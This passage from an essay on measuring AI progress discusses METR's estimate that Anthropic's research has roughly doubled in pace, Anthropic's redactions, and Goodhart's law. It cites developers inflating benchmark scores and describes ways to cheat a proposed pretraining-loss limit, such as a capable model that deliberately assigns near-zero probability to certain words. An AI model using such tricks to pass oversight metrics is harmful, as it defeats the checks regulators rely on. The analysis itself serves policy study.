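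METR expressed the broad claim as a ratio of 1.9, the figure that Lifland and his colleagues relied on. The ratio is the rate at which scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen since October 2025, divided by the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, so 1 would mean that the rate hadn't changed. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for problems that the interval leaves out, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

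A ratio close to 1, or an interval that included 1, would have counted against the claim, and many people expected a ratio near that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that people who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails once the graph includes the company's unreleased models.

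The result is still fragile, because the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the speed-up isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Measuring the speed-up doesn't show that AI caused it. The obvious alternative is that Anthropic had started adding computing power faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident this doesn't explain the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. METR's guess that AI's current share is 80 per cent didn't come from an experiment comparing teams with and without AI, so it is much harder to refute than the ratio.

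Readers can't check much of this themselves because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR lists the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. Anthropic's reason is understandable, since publishing the evidence might have sped up the progress that worries people. But the redactions leave the public having to trust METR's judgment on a matter that affects everyone.

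Even so, having a number made a difference. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is dramatically speeding up its research. In a public document in August, it said that its research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speed-up had passed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

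*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic had said it met the threshold. If Anthropic had promised only to watch for "dramatic" acceleration, METR would have had much less to hold it to.

### When the number becomes the goal

The August episode is also an example of false precision. A sharp threshold encourages people to argue over differences too small to measure. The indicator showed a speed-up of 1.97, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was true of it, but nobody can measure the pace of research to within 2 per cent. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's progress could be off by half or more.

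A worse problem arises when people start aiming for the number. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. The usual version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Branford and Kraft give an example from Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, said the results had been "fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Buyers who chose Llama 4 for those scores couldn't get all of them from a single model, and competitors who reported honestly looked worse than they should have.

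FrontierMath is a less clear case. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but neither it nor Epoch AI disclosed this until OpenAI announced strong results for its o3 model. Their agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems was only verbal. None of this shows that OpenAI did train on them. But rival developers and the mathematicians who wrote the problems had to trust that it hadn't, which made a good benchmark less valuable as evidence.

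Goodhart's law applies just as much when developers want a model to score badly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not train models that exceed them until they can monitor AI better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a crude way to cheat. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter "z". Its loss would be infinite because it gives every word with a "z" a probability of zero, so it would rank as the worst model ever made by that measure.

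Auditors would notice that, but they might miss something subtler. Suppose a model gives one harmless word in every thousand such a low probability that the loss on that word rises by 100 bits. The average loss then rises by 0.1 bits per word, twice the threshold in the earlier example, though the model is almost as capable as before.

Developers could also obey the limit honestly and still make rapid progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, then advance suddenly once the limit was lifted. They would still support the limit, alongside others, because it would gain time and an outside judge could improve it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but he too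 sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

### What nobody scores, and what scoring costs

Measurement also draws attention away from whatever is hard to measure. METR's ratio covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica warns that it's unclear how far the finding applies to more complex work. But "twice as fast" is easy to repeat, and "on well-specified tasks" is the first part people leave out. The redactions made this worse because METR formed its view largely from evidence it couldn't publish, so the public debate has centred on a benchmark index that it could.

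Benchmarks sometimes underrepresent groups of people. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. A developer trying to raise scores on those benchmarks has little reason to fix a model's mistakes about Lagos or Dhaka. Those mistakes hurt users there but don't show up in the score.

Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR paid developers $150 an hour in its 2025 trial. At that rate, having four people attempt one 40-hour task would cost $24,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $720,000, before counting replacements for people who fail. The same four-person test on a task that takes a month would cost about $100,000. AI developers might also release another model before the last person finished.

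Paying developers less can also make a study less informative. METR cut the rate to $50 an hour for its follow-up trial. It believes this changed which developers took part, which is one of several reasons it regards the results as only very weak evidence of how much AI speeds people up (METR, 2026).

### When rough words are the better choice

A rough claim is often good enough when the decision isn't close. A company deciding whether to let its programmers try AI doesn't need to know whether it would save them 20 or 40 per cent of their time, since a trial costs little. We also don't need a scale with equal units to say that the best models of 2026 are better at mathematics than those of 2023.

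It is also more honest to use rough words when the data are thin. Earlier in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of the trend, Todd reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was too early to tell whether AI was accelerating. He could have fitted a curve to the last few models and reported a doubling time to one decimal place, but that would have been less informative, even though it looked more scientific.

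There is a good case for rough wording in law. A threshold of exactly five ECI points would encourage developers to stop at four, or to find benchmarks on which their new model does badly. "Significantly greater capabilities" is harder to game, because an agency can look at everything a model does, including things no benchmark covers. Courts use phrases like "reasonable care" for much the same reason. But with rough wording, a developer can't be sure in advance which models have to wait, and officials gain a power that they could use arbitrarily.

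That trade is worth making only if the rest of the rule is exact. A law could leave "significantly greater" to judgment and still specify which agency decides, which model it uses for comparison, what evidence the developer must provide, and when the decision is due. If developers had to wait for the agency's ruling, they would gain nothing by arguing about the phrase.
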